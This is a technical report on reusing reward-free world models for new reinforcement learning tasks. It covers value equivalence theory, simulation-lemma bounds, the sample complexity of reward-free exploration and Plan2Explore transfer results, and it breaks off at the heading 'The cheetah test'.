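# Transfer of Reward-Free World Models to New Tasks and Reward Functions

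## Background: changing the reward while keeping the model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores how well it is doing at a task. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how their actions will change the environment. The effect of an action usually doesn't depend on the task, so a world model learned without reward could in principle serve many tasks, with only the reward changing from one to the next. However, a model trained around a single task's reward may leave out details that the next task needs.

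### One environment, many rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy π picks an action in each state. Its value in state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow, V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], and the agent looks for the policy with the highest value.

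A robot arm works at a desk with a mug, a drawer and a lamp. On Monday its owner wants the mug on a coaster, on Tuesday the drawer shut, and on Wednesday the lamp lit. The dynamics, P, are the same on all three days, so the same push always moves the mug equally far. Only the reward function, r, changes. Monday's reward might be minus the distance from mug to coaster, and Tuesday's might be 1 when the drawer is closed and 0 otherwise. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) formalises this as a family of decision processes that share everything except the reward function.

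In practice, the world model is not fully independent of the reward, because an agent learns the dynamics only where it has been. A robot arm that has spent a month on the drawer has data on the drawer in every position but very little on the lamp. Reward can therefore affect a world model through the behaviour that collects the training data, as well as through the training loss.

### The parts of a latent world model

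Camera images are large, so most world models compress them and predict in the compressed space. The typical parts are these:

- The encoder, z = h(x), turns an observation x into a latent state z.
- The dynamics, z′ = d(z, a), predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- The decoder, which some models leave out, turns z back into an observation.
- The reward head, R(z, a), predicts the immediate reward.
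- The value head, V(z), also called the critic, predicts the discounted sum of future rewards.
- The policy, π(z), also called the actor, chooses actions.

The encoder, dynamics and decoder describe the environment, while the reward head, value head and policy are specific to a task. Replacing only the reward head is not enough to switch tasks, because the value head still estimates returns under the old reward and the policy was trained to maximize that reward.

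There are two common ways to get behaviour from such a model. In imagination training, the policy and value head learn from trajectories that the model generates. In model-predictive control (MPC), the agent simulates many action sequences, scores each one, executes the start of the best one and then plans again. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scores a sequence of H steps by its predicted rewards plus a value estimate for the final state, R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᴴV(z_H). When the reward changes, a planner with a new reward head but no new value head can account for the new reward only over the next H steps, so a lamp that takes longer to reach doesn't affect its choice of actions.

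### Training objectives

Models with the same parts can learn very different latent states, depending on what the training loss penalises.

One option is to train the model by reconstruction. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) train their DreamerV3 agent to rebuild each observation from the latent state, while other loss terms pull the predicted and encoded latent states together. Rebuilding an image of the desk trains the encoder to record the mug, drawer and lamp, whichever of them the current task involves. But the standard DreamerV3 loss also fits rewards, so the usual agent's model is still a single-reward model, though the reward shapes it only mildly. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients, and found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction.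 This suggests that removing the reward term would reduce performance only slightly, though they measured performance on the training task, not on a new one.

A second option drops the decoder and predicts latent states only. The danger is collapse: an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes prediction perfect and useless. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compare DreamerV3 with two decoder-free variants. NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output for the next observation. R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoder's output for the current observation, and leaves forecasting to the dynamics loss that all three models share. Both variants guard against collapse with a penalty on the matrix C of correlations between the paired features:

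Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + 0.0005 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum is small when each feature agrees with its partner, which a constant feature cannot do. The second is small when different features carry different information. Neither sum includes the reward.

The third option trains on reward and value. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose loss adds up the errors in predicted reward, value and policy over five imagined steps. Its hidden state does not have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The model only has to predict value correctly, a property known as value equivalence. TD-MPC2 also predicts reward and value, but adds a latent-consistency term, the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the observation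 that followed. This term pushes the model towards the real dynamics, but its target is the encoder's own output, so if the encoder has discarded information about the mug, the term does nothing to recover it.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, say that the latent states of current neural world models are generally tied to the training task and therefore hard to reuse. The losses alone don't establish this, because a loss that ignores the mug allows the encoder to drop it but doesn't force it to. Experiments have to measure how much a single-reward model loses.

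To make a world model reward-free, task reward must be kept from influencing both the exploration policy and the latent state. Keller and colleagues drive exploration with an intrinsic reward, such as novelty. They still record task rewards and train a reward head to predict them from the latent state, but they block its gradients so that it doesn't shape that state. A smaller amount of task information can still enter through episode endings, which many world models, including theirs, learn to predict. For example, if a robot arm's episodes end whenever the mug falls off the desk, the endings indicate that the mug matters. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) point out in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that in some common environments the end of an episode correlates directly with the task, and that some supposedly unsupervised methods perform much worse without that signal.

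### What can carry over to a new task

An agent can keep four things when its reward changes: its stored data, encoder, dynamics model and policy. For the desk arm, the data are recordings of its past movements, the encoder locates a mug in an image, the dynamics model predicts how a pushed mug slides, and the policy includes habits such as reaching towards objects. Experiments differ in which of these they keep, and "the agent transferred" can refer to any of them.

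Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) introduced *URLB*, a widely used benchmark in which an agent first explores with simulated robots without task reward, then practices briefly on a task. They copied the weights of the encoder, policy and value head into the second phase and discarded the stored experience. Their agents had no world model, so they had no learned dynamics to transfer.

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) applied world models to the same benchmark and decided separately whether to keep each pretrained part. They always kept the model and continued training it, but discarded the value head because it had learned to predict intrinsic reward, which differs from task reward in scale and meaning. They kept the policy for walking robots, where nearly every movement changes the reward. They discarded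 it for an arm that had to reach a particular spot, since a policy trained to seek out new situations can carry the arm past its target.

Keller and colleagues keep the model and the stored data but reinitialize the policy, value head and reward head. Any gain therefore can't come from the old policy. It might owe as much to the stored data as to the model's learned weights, though, because an agent with a lot of stored data could train a new model on it.

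### Transfer protocols

"Zero-shot" has a strict meaning and a loose one. Touati and colleagues require the agent to produce a good policy as soon as it has the reward function, using only elementary computations and no further planning or learning. World models don't meet this standard because they need either planning or imagination training for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues also rule out planning, arguing that it creates behaviours the agent had not already encoded, but they admit that the boundary is unclear because nobody has fixed how much computation at test time is too much. Researchers who work on world models mostly use the loose sense, in which zero-shot means no further interaction with the environment. Tamassia and colleagues define it that way, and this report does too.

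Zero-shot in the loose sense means that the agent takes no additional steps in the environment for the new task, but adapting to that task still involves a good deal of work. In the procedure for the Plan2Explore agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), the experimenter supplies a reward function, which is used to label the stored data. A reward head is then trained on those labels, and a new policy is trained in imagination. In the study by Keller and colleagues, training the policy took as many as 500,000 updates.

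Needing reward labels is a real limitation. A computer can label a year of old recordings in minutes if Monday's reward is a formula over the mug's position, but not if it is the owner's nod of approval. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) stress that standard zero-shot practice assumes a ready set of states paired with rewards, and that no such set exists when the agent can observe the reward only by acting. The agent then has to explore again to find the reward. Similarly, Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for cases with an explicit reward function, and call a method "few-shot, zero-planning" when it works from reward samples.

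In the more common usage, few-shot transfer allows a small amount of new interaction with the environment, though this can still mean hundreds of thousands of steps. Keller and colleagues allow 200,000 steps for a simulated two-legged walker and 500,000 for Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and crafts tools. Fine-tuning means continuing to train weights the agent already has, so an experiment can be both few-shot and fine-tuned, and many are. On the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, the agent gets up to 2 million steps without task reward and then 100,000 steps with it. The second phase supplies new data from the region that matters for the task, which can fill gaps in the model as well as train the policy.

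Goal-image protocols replace the reward function with a picture of the desired outcome. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) presents LEXA, an agent whose policy takes a goal image as input and reaches test goals with no further training. It can do this because the policy was trained during the reward-free phase, when it learned in imagination to reach images from the agent's own past and practised in the real environment for as many episodes as the agent spent exploring.

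Using a goal image also requires choosing a measure of closeness to serve as the reward. Mendonca and colleagues tried the angle between latent vectors and a learned estimate of how many time steps separate two images. The angle suits goals that are body poses, but for a desk it puts too much weight on the position of the arm, which is easy to match, and the resulting policies ignore the objects. A goal image can also specify more than the user intends. For example, a photograph of the lit lamp also fixes the mug's position.

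### Scores and baselines

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so most studies report a normalised score, 100 × J / J_ref, where J is the agent's average return and J_ref is the return of a reference agent, usually one trained on the task with reward for a long time. The score depends on which reference agent is used. In Rajeswar and colleagues' results, the fine-tuned agent's return on one arm-reaching task is 192, which is 95% of the return of the benchmark's expert (203) and 83% of the return of a Dreamer agent trained with reward for 2 million frames (231).

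A bigger choice is which agent to compare with. Comparing with an agent trained from scratch, with the same amount of task practice, tests whether pretraining helped. Keller and colleagues report an agent that explored Craftax without reward, practised the task for 500,000 steps and scored 15.8, which is 168% higher than the 5.9 scored by an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to catch up, or 6.2 times as many. Those 500,000 steps exclude the 5 million steps of earlier exploration, so for one task the pretrained agent used more interaction in total (5.5 million steps against 3.11 million). If a second task showed the same saving, the pretrained agent would have used slightly less interaction across the two tasks (6 million steps against 6.22 million).

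An agent that trains on the task with reward throughout is a much harder standard. In the same game, the best zero-shot agent of Keller and colleagues reached 51% of the reward-trained agent's return, so a large gap remains. Both numbers accurately describe transfer in Craftax, but either one alone would be misleading.

A comparison with random exploration tests the exploration method, not reward-free models in general, because an agent that collects its data by random actions also ends up with a reward-free world model. The comparison is still useful, and some methods fail it. Many of the intrinsic rewards that beat random exploration on simple simulated robots did no better than it in Craftax.

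None of these baselines directly compares a reward-free model with a single-reward one. That requires a comparison agent trained on one task and tested on another. Keller and colleagues train a walker agent to stand, use what it learned to train new policies for walking and running, and subtract its score from that of each reward-free agent. A positive difference favours reward-free learning, but it doesn't show whether the standing reward hurt transfer through the loss or through the data, since an agent that has learned to stand still collects little experience of running. Touati and colleagues remove the difference in data by giving their reference agent the same fixed recordings as the reward-free one, with reward labels added.

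## What theory says a model must keep to serve a new reward

A single task's reward can narrow a world model through the training loss or through the data, and theorists have mostly studied these two problems separately. Work on value equivalence describes which errors a model can contain without harming a given set of plans. Theorists studying reward-free exploration measure how much data an agent needs before it can plan for a reward it has not seen.

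### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, the update that planners apply repeatedly to work out values. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the operator is

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)],

where π picks the action a and the dynamics give the next state s′. Applying it again and again, from any starting v, converges to the true value function of π. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, so it has its own operator, T̂_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

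T̂_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

If the model's reward is correct, as it is when an experimenter supplies the reward function, the reward terms cancel and the model only has to get the expected value of v(s′) right for every v in 𝒱. It can be wrong about which states follow, as long as the errors average out for each v. For example, it can confuse a half-open drawer with a closed one if no function in 𝒱 distinguishes them.

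Each policy or function added to the sets gives the model more equations to satisfy, so the set of suitable models can only shrink or stay the same. An environment with S states and A actions has (S − 1)SA free transition probabilities. Grimm and colleagues show that, given m independent policies and k independent functions, the value-equivalent transition models form a set of dimension at most S(SA − mk). With four states and two actions, 24 probabilities are free. Two policies that between them cover both actions lower the bound to 16 with two functions, 8 with three and 0 with four, when only the true dynamics remain. Theorems about general agents approach the same conclusion by starting from an agent's competence at many goals.

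A new reward brings new value functions, which may lie outside 𝒱. A model that is correct for the functions in 𝒱 is also correct for all their linear combinations, so it can serve a new task whose value functions are such combinations, provided Π covers the policies involved. The old guarantee doesn't apply to any other task.

Grimm and colleagues see the narrow focus as an advantage, because a small model can't represent everything. They compared value-equivalent models with models fitted by maximum likelihood, which match the observed transitions regardless of how a planner will use the model. When they restricted the models' capacity in a four-room maze, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, the value-equivalent models generally produced better policies. In the maze and the catching game, the gap was largest under the tightest restrictions. They tested each model on its environment's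 usual reward, so the results don't show how well specialised models perform when the reward changes.

### Proper value equivalence

One application of the Bellman operator, checked against every possible function, pins down the whole environment, including parts that no task uses. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relax the test by applying the operator k times before comparing the results. As k grows without limit, the starting function stops mattering, and the condition becomes

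V̂_π = V_π for every π in Π.

A model that meets this condition gives each policy in Π its correct long-run value. Even when Π contains every policy, many different models can do this, and the best policy in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues show one such model for the four-room maze. The model's trajectories include many diagonal moves, which the maze doesn't allow, but every policy has the same value in the model as in the maze.

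This example shows why a guarantee for one reward does not extend to another. The false diagonal moves balance out under the maze's original reward, but they need not do so under a reward for standing on some other square. A planner using the new reward could choose a route that doesn't exist.

The guarantee of optimal planning also depends on which policies Π contains. Including all deterministic policies is enough, but leaving out even one can break the guarantee if it is the only optimal policy. Grimm and colleagues prove, under a smoothness assumption, that minimising MuZero's loss also minimises a proper value equivalence error, but only for the policy that is collecting the data. Whether MuZero's model is accurate for other policies, even under the same reward, therefore has to be tested experimentally. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss term for stored past policies, MuZero's median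 score across 57 Atari games improved slightly.

### Discarded information and missing coverage

An environment whose state is two bits, x and y, shows how discarded information differs from missing data. One action flips x and the other flips y. Each episode starts with x = 0 and a random y. Reward A is 1 on every step that begins with x = 1, and reward B is 1 on every step that begins with y = 1.

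A latent state that keeps x and drops y is exact for reward A. Because the next x and the reward depend only on the current x and the action, the model gives the right value to every policy that acts on x alone. These include an optimal policy, which flips x once and then flips y forever to leave x at 1. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally in the 2021 paper that if the values of all the policies in Π depend only on x, a proper value equivalent model can give y any dynamics.

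For reward B the same latent state is useless. A policy that reads only x chooses its actions without any information about how y started, so y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every step. Every such policy averages exactly 0.5 per step. A new reward head, a better planner or more imagination training can't raise that figure. With the full state, the agent flips y if it is 0 and then keeps flipping x, which averages 0.995 over a 100-step episode. (If the agent could see reward B while acting, it could infer y from the payments, so the limit of 0.5 applies to policies that see only the latent state.)

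A model can lose y even when its training data contains it. An agent that is optimal for reward A flips y on nearly every step, so its recordings contain many examples of y changing. A new encoder trained on those recordings could recover y without further interaction.

Now suppose the latent state keeps both bits, but the data contain no flips of y. The agent can see the value of y, and its model correctly predicts that flipping x leaves y unchanged. The model has no examples of the action that flips y, so it has to extrapolate. If it predicts that this action changes nothing, both actions have the same predicted value in every state under reward B, and an agent that breaks ties at random again averages 0.5.

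The score is the same as before, but this time retraining the encoder on the same recordings doesn't help, because they contain nothing about flipping y. The agent needs new data. Since the dynamics are deterministic, one trial of the missing action in each of the four states is enough.

Training on a single reward can cause either failure. An experimenter can tell them apart by retraining the encoder on the old data, or by collecting new data while keeping the old encoder.

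### How one-step errors grow

Most learned models are neither blind to part of the state nor completely ignorant of an action. They are slightly wrong in many places, and a planner chains their predictions together. The simulation lemma limits the damage. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let ε_R be the largest error in the model's reward, and let ε_T be the largest total error in its next-state probabilities, found by summing the absolute differences over all next states. In the form given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, the lemma states that for every policy and every starting state

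|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. The contribution of reward errors to the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, and that of transition errors grows with its square. For a model with a perfect reward and ε_T = 0.01, a discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps and a bound of 0.45 out of a maximum value of 10. A discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps and a bound of 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5 out of 100, 110 times the earlier bound.

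Lobel and Parr found that the classic bound is too pessimistic at long horizons. The usual proof lets misplaced probability pile up step after step until it exceeds the total probability available. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions over states overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which gives the bound

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

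In the example, this bound is 33.1 instead of 49.5, and no smaller bound is possible because a model can have exactly this error. A lamp that stays lit once it is on and gives a reward of 1 per step has a true value of 100. If the model gives the lamp a 0.5% chance per step of going out for good, ε_T is 0.01 and the predicted value is 66.9, an error of 33.1. A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the real optimum by up to twice the value error, or about 66 points out of 100 under this bound. Small one-step errors therefore don't guarantee a good plan over a long horizon, though typical losses may be far below the worst case.

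The transition term in the lemma doesn't depend on the reward function. If ε_T is small enough, the model supports good planning for every reward between 0 and 1, which is the formal argument for learning dynamics without a task. However, ε_T has to be small in every state and for every action. In the two-bit example with the missing flips, the model always predicts the wrong next state for one action, so ε_T is 2, the largest possible value, even though the model fits its training data perfectly.

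*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that fits this situation better. It measures model error on the training distribution and adds a term for the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. If the best policy for a new reward behaves very differently from the one that collected the data, the second term is large, no matter how low the training loss is.

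Better analysis can't remove the dependence on the horizon, because the bound is already tight. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from the learning objective. Value equivalence is one such objective, since it concentrates accuracy on the policies and values that planning will use. But if the reward is still unknown, it is hard to decide where the model should be most accurate. The alternative is to gather enough data to make it accurate everywhere a policy might go.

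### How much data every reward needs

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) calculates how much data an agent needs to serve an arbitrary reward when its states can be listed in a table. The agent first explores without reward for a number of episodes, each H steps long. It then receives a reward function and, using only its stored data, has to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible.

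Their algorithm defines a separate reward for each combination of state and time step, given only for being in that state at that time. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns policies that collect each of these rewards. The agent then samples episodes from all of these policies, counts the transitions to estimate the dynamics, and plans in the estimated model once the real reward is available. The analysis ignores states that are almost impossible to reach under any policy, because they contribute almost nothing to any return. For the remaining states, it guarantees that no policy visits a state and action more than 2SAH times as often as the data-collecting policies do, which makes the coverage requirement precise.

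With S states and A actions, this takes on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. All the bounds here omit constants and most logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes. When the agent knows its one reward in advance, about H²SA/ε² is enough. Preparing for any possible reward can therefore require about S times as many episodes, so an environment with 1,000 states could take about a thousand times as many.

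Value equivalence helps explain the extra factor. To plan for one reward, the agent mainly needs the expected value of the next state for each state and action. The number of samples needed to estimate this average doesn't depend on how many next states there are. To plan for every reward, the agent needs the full probability distribution over up to S next states. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound using an environment where an action leads to many end states with nearly equal probabilities. An agent that can plan for exponentially many different rewards over those end states must have learned the small differences between the probabilities.

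Most agents don't need to prepare for exponentially many rewards. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) considers N tasks that are fixed in advance but hidden from the agent while it explores. The algorithm sets the reward to zero and follows a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It needs at most about log(N)H⁵SA/ε² episodes, and the paper proves a lower bound of log(N)H²SA/ε². Neither bound has the extra factor of S, and both grow only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, which is about 7 for 1,000 tasks.

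Their setting is also harder than that of Jin and colleagues in one respect, because the agent sees only noisy samples of reward attached to its stored transitions, never the reward functions themselves. It has to estimate N reward functions as well as the dynamics, so no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

Later papers improved the dependence on H when the dynamics can change between time steps. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, reached H³SA/ε² episodes for a moderate number of fixed, hidden rewards, the same as for one known reward. But their result has an additional term that is negligible only when ε is extremely small, around 10⁻¹³ for 100 states, 4 actions and 50 steps. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, reduced that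 term, which raised this threshold to about 0.0002. They also proved that arbitrary rewards require H³S²A/ε² episodes, which existing algorithms already achieve.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, removed the additional term for the case where the agent knows all M rewards while it explores. Their lower bound contains the factor min{log M, S}, so the bound grows with log M until log M reaches S, the number of states. With 100 states, this happens at around 10⁴³ rewards.

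| Rewards the agent must serve | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One, known in advance | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| M, known in advance | H³SA log M/ε² | H³SA min{log M, S}/ε² |
| A moderate number, fixed but hidden | H³SA/ε² + H⁴S²A/ε | H³SA/ε² |
| Any reward, chosen after exploration | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |

The third row applies to the owner of the desk robot, who might think of a few hundred tasks. Meeting the full S² requirement protects against rewards that someone designs, after looking at the data, to expose whatever the agent failed to learn.

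### From tables to neural networks

These bounds don't carry over directly to world models that learn from images, because they are for tabular models, which treat every state as unrelated to the others. A desk with 20 switches has 2²⁰ states, or about a million, and S² is about a trillion, so the tabular bounds would make reward-free learning look hopeless. A neural network could learn how one switch works and apply that to all million combinations. The bounds don't account for this kind of generalisation. They also don't guarantee that a generalisation, such as the model's guess about the missing flip of y, will be correct.

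The tabular results also assume that the agent observes the true state. They measure only coverage, so a neural agent whose encoder has dropped y could explore thoroughly enough to satisfy every bound in the table and still fail on reward B.

Planning is another source of error. Jin and colleagues guarantee a policy within 3ε of the optimum, where 2ε comes from errors in the estimated dynamics and ε from imperfect planning. When the states and actions fit in a table, value iteration can solve the estimated model exactly. Training a neural policy in imagination has no such guarantee, so an agent with an accurate model may still perform poorly on a new reward.

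The theory closest to neural networks concerns linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) describes an agent for this setting that uses its own uncertainty as the exploration reward. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) reports that the penalty for not knowing the reward disappears in this setting, so the extra factor of S is specific to the tabular case. Both papers assume the features are given, whereas a world model has to learn its encoder from data.

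## Experiments that change only the reward after exploration

When an agent learns its features from camera images, only experiments can show whether its model works for a reward it has never seen. The best-known tests are of Plan2Explore, the reward-free agent that Sekar and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### How Plan2Explore explores

Plan2Explore learns a recurrent latent model with an image decoder. An encoder turns the current image into features h, and one network combines h with the previous latent state and action to compute the current latent state s. A second network predicts s from the previous state and action alone, so the agent can predict future states without new images.

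Alongside this model, Sekar and colleagues train five small networks, each of which takes a latent state and an action and predicts the features of the next image. The five start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they give different answers about situations that the data don't cover. Their disagreement is the intrinsic reward:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (μₖ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a))²

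Here K is 5, μₖ is the forecast of network k, and μ̄ is the mean of the five forecasts. As the agent collects data about a situation, the forecasts converge and the reward for returning there shrinks.

Disagreement behaves differently from prediction error when the environment is random. Suppose a lamp on the robot arm's desk flickers unpredictably. An agent rewarded for prediction error could watch the lamp forever, because its forecasts never become accurate. With enough data, however, all five networks forecast the lamp's average brightness, so their forecasts agree and an agent rewarded for disagreement stops earning reward for watching it.

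The formula approximates expected information gain. Let w stand for the unknown parameters of the best dynamics model. The information that the next features, h′, would give about w is

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − H(h′ | w, s, a),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next features, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew w. The five networks stand in for possible values of w. Each assumes a fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term constant, so the agent only has to maximise the first. That term has no convenient formula, but it grows as the forecasts spread apart, and Sekar and colleagues therefore use their variance.

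After a few random episodes, the agent repeatedly trains the world model on its stored data, trains the five predictors, trains an exploration policy in imagination to maximise their future disagreement, and runs that policy in the environment to collect more data. Planning in the model lets the agent head for unfamiliar situations several steps away. When Sekar and colleagues limited this planning to one step, the agent's later score on a task where a simulated cheetah must run fell from 784 to 9.

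Seeking out model errors has a justification that holds for every reward at once. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, consider an exploration policy that maximises the model's expected error. No other policy meets larger errors on average, so the error under this policy limits the loss for any reward:

regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² · E[TV(T̂, T)]

Regret is how far the policy trained in the model falls short of the best possible policy. TV is the total variation distance between the learned dynamics T̂ and the true dynamics T, or half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The proof assumes that the latent state keeps all relevant information and that the agent finds the best policy in its model. A real agent doesn't know its model's error and has to estimate it from disagreement.

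Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, so an imagined path can earn full reward at every step for revisiting the same uncertain corridor junction, as *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's method subtracts the disagreement that earlier steps already explain. In a maze of several rooms, it completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore with the same kind of ensemble. But it transferred less well in tests by Keller and colleagues, who gave pretrained agents some practice on new tasks. The average gain over training from scratch, as a percentage of the reward-trained agent's score, was 19.8% with plain disagreement and 10.7% with their implementation of the newer method.

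### Relabelling stored data

To adapt to a task after exploration, the agent labels its stored transitions with the new reward, fits a reward head to the labels and trains a new actor and critic on rollouts from its world model. For few-shot transfer, it also runs its new policy in the environment, adds the episodes to its data and repeats the process.

The labels are necessary because the policy trains on latent states, whereas people write reward functions in terms of other quantities. The reward for running, for example, depends on speed in metres per second, and no single number in the latent state has to equal that speed. The reward head learns from labelled examples to predict the reward from the latent state.

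In a later version of Sekar and colleagues' released code, the replication commands specify a task from the start. With one setting, only the decoder's gradients train the world model, so the task's rewards don't shape the latent state.

Relabelling can't make up for events the agent never saw. If the desk arm never lit the lamp while exploring, every label for "lamp lit" is 0. A reward head trained on those labels has no examples of success, even if the dynamics model correctly predicts what the switch does.

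*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) avoids writing a reward formula for each task by using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to supply the reward while a robot policy trains in a learned world model. The policies were first fine-tuned on a single demonstration, and they then improved on every group of unseen tasks. Errors in the reward limited the improvement on one group. On another, a usable reward was not enough without an accurate world model, as the gain was only 0.8% with the least accurate model and 33.4% with the most accurate one.

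Tamassia and colleagues change the world model instead. Their model predicts reward only from a set of symbolic components in its latent state, so it can adapt without further interaction to a new reward defined over the same symbols. This works only for tasks that those symbols can express.

### Zero-shot and few-shot scores

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots and mechanical systems. They mainly compared it with Dreamer, which has the same kind of world model but received the task reward throughout training. The agents saw only 64 × 64 images, and each had 3.5 million environment steps. Each experiment used three random seeds. The highest possible score on each task is 1,000.

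| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random exploration | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 563.58 | 489.26 | 342.11 | 694.77 |
| Hopper Hop | 432.58 | 389.64 | 12.11 | 336.57 |
| Cheetah Run | 784.45 | 495.55 | 0.78 | 888.84 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 792.71 | 56.80 | 16.96 | 829.21 |
| Finger Spin | 655.40 | 661.96 | 676.50 | 333.73 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 270.83 | 289.65 | 464.01 | 435.56 |
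| Quadruped Walk | 182.87 | 368.45 | 129.73 | 921.25 |
| Reacher Hard | 66.76 | 123.50 | 4.10 | 438.34 |

The curiosity agent earns intrinsic reward for prediction error. Like the random explorer, it trains its task policy in imagination after the exploration phase.

Sekar and colleagues write that Plan2Explore "almost matches" Dreamer, the reward-trained agent they call an oracle. Across the 20 tasks, Plan2Explore's average zero-shot score is 81% of Dreamer's. It reaches at least 90% of Dreamer's score on nine tasks but less than two thirds on six. The claim is most accurate for the eight tasks also used in their few-shot test, where Plan2Explore averages 637 zero-shot against Dreamer's 702, or 91%. On the other twelve, it averages 515 against 690, or 75%.

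Dreamer's scores are also not an upper limit, since Plan2Explore beats it on Hopper Hop. This is probably because the one-legged robot gets almost no reward until it learns to hop, so an agent trained on reward has little to guide it. On Finger Spin, even random exploration gets twice Dreamer's score, so the comparison with Dreamer on that task reflects Dreamer's difficulties more than Plan2Explore's strengths.

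Random exploration also matches or beats Plan2Explore on four tasks (Cartpole Balance, Finger Spin, Finger Turn Easy and Finger Turn Hard), where random actions seem to produce enough useful data. The evidence for seeking out disagreement comes from tasks such as Cheetah Run and Pendulum Swingup, where random exploration scores close to zero. Plan2Explore scores higher than curiosity on twelve tasks and lower on eight, and Pendulum Swingup alone accounts for half of its lead in the average.

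Individual scores are best treated with some caution. On Reacher Easy, Dreamer scored 919 after 1.15 million steps in the few-shot experiment but 544 after 3.5 million steps in this one. The Walker Stand scores, 331 for Plan2Explore and 656 for Dreamer, are also odd. The benchmark's walking reward is its standing reward multiplied by a factor of at most 1, so Plan2Explore's walking policy, which scored 911, should score at least that much at standing. Either the standing policies trained badly or something went wrong in those runs. With three seeds and a score averaged over the last 20 episodes, a 100-point gap on one task is weak evidence.

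Another limitation is that the commands in the released code start a separate exploration run for each task, even when two tasks use the same robot. The 20 scores show that an agent can prepare for a task without its reward, but they are less direct evidence that one trained model can be reused for many rewards.

In the few-shot experiment, the agents explored for 1 million steps without reward and then practised each of eight tasks for 150,000 steps. Plan2Explore averaged 643.73, or 92% of the 700.27 that Dreamer reached with reward for all 1.15 million steps. Curiosity averaged 537.95 and random exploration 155.23. Plan2Explore again did better than Dreamer on Hopper Hop (307 against 163) but remained well behind on the sparse-reward version of Cartpole Swingup (517 against 758). Its few-shot average is close to the 637 it reached on these tasks after 3.5 million steps of pure exploration.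 A small amount of task practice may therefore replace a lot of exploration, but the two averages come from separate runs, so they give only a rough idea of how much.

### The cheetah test

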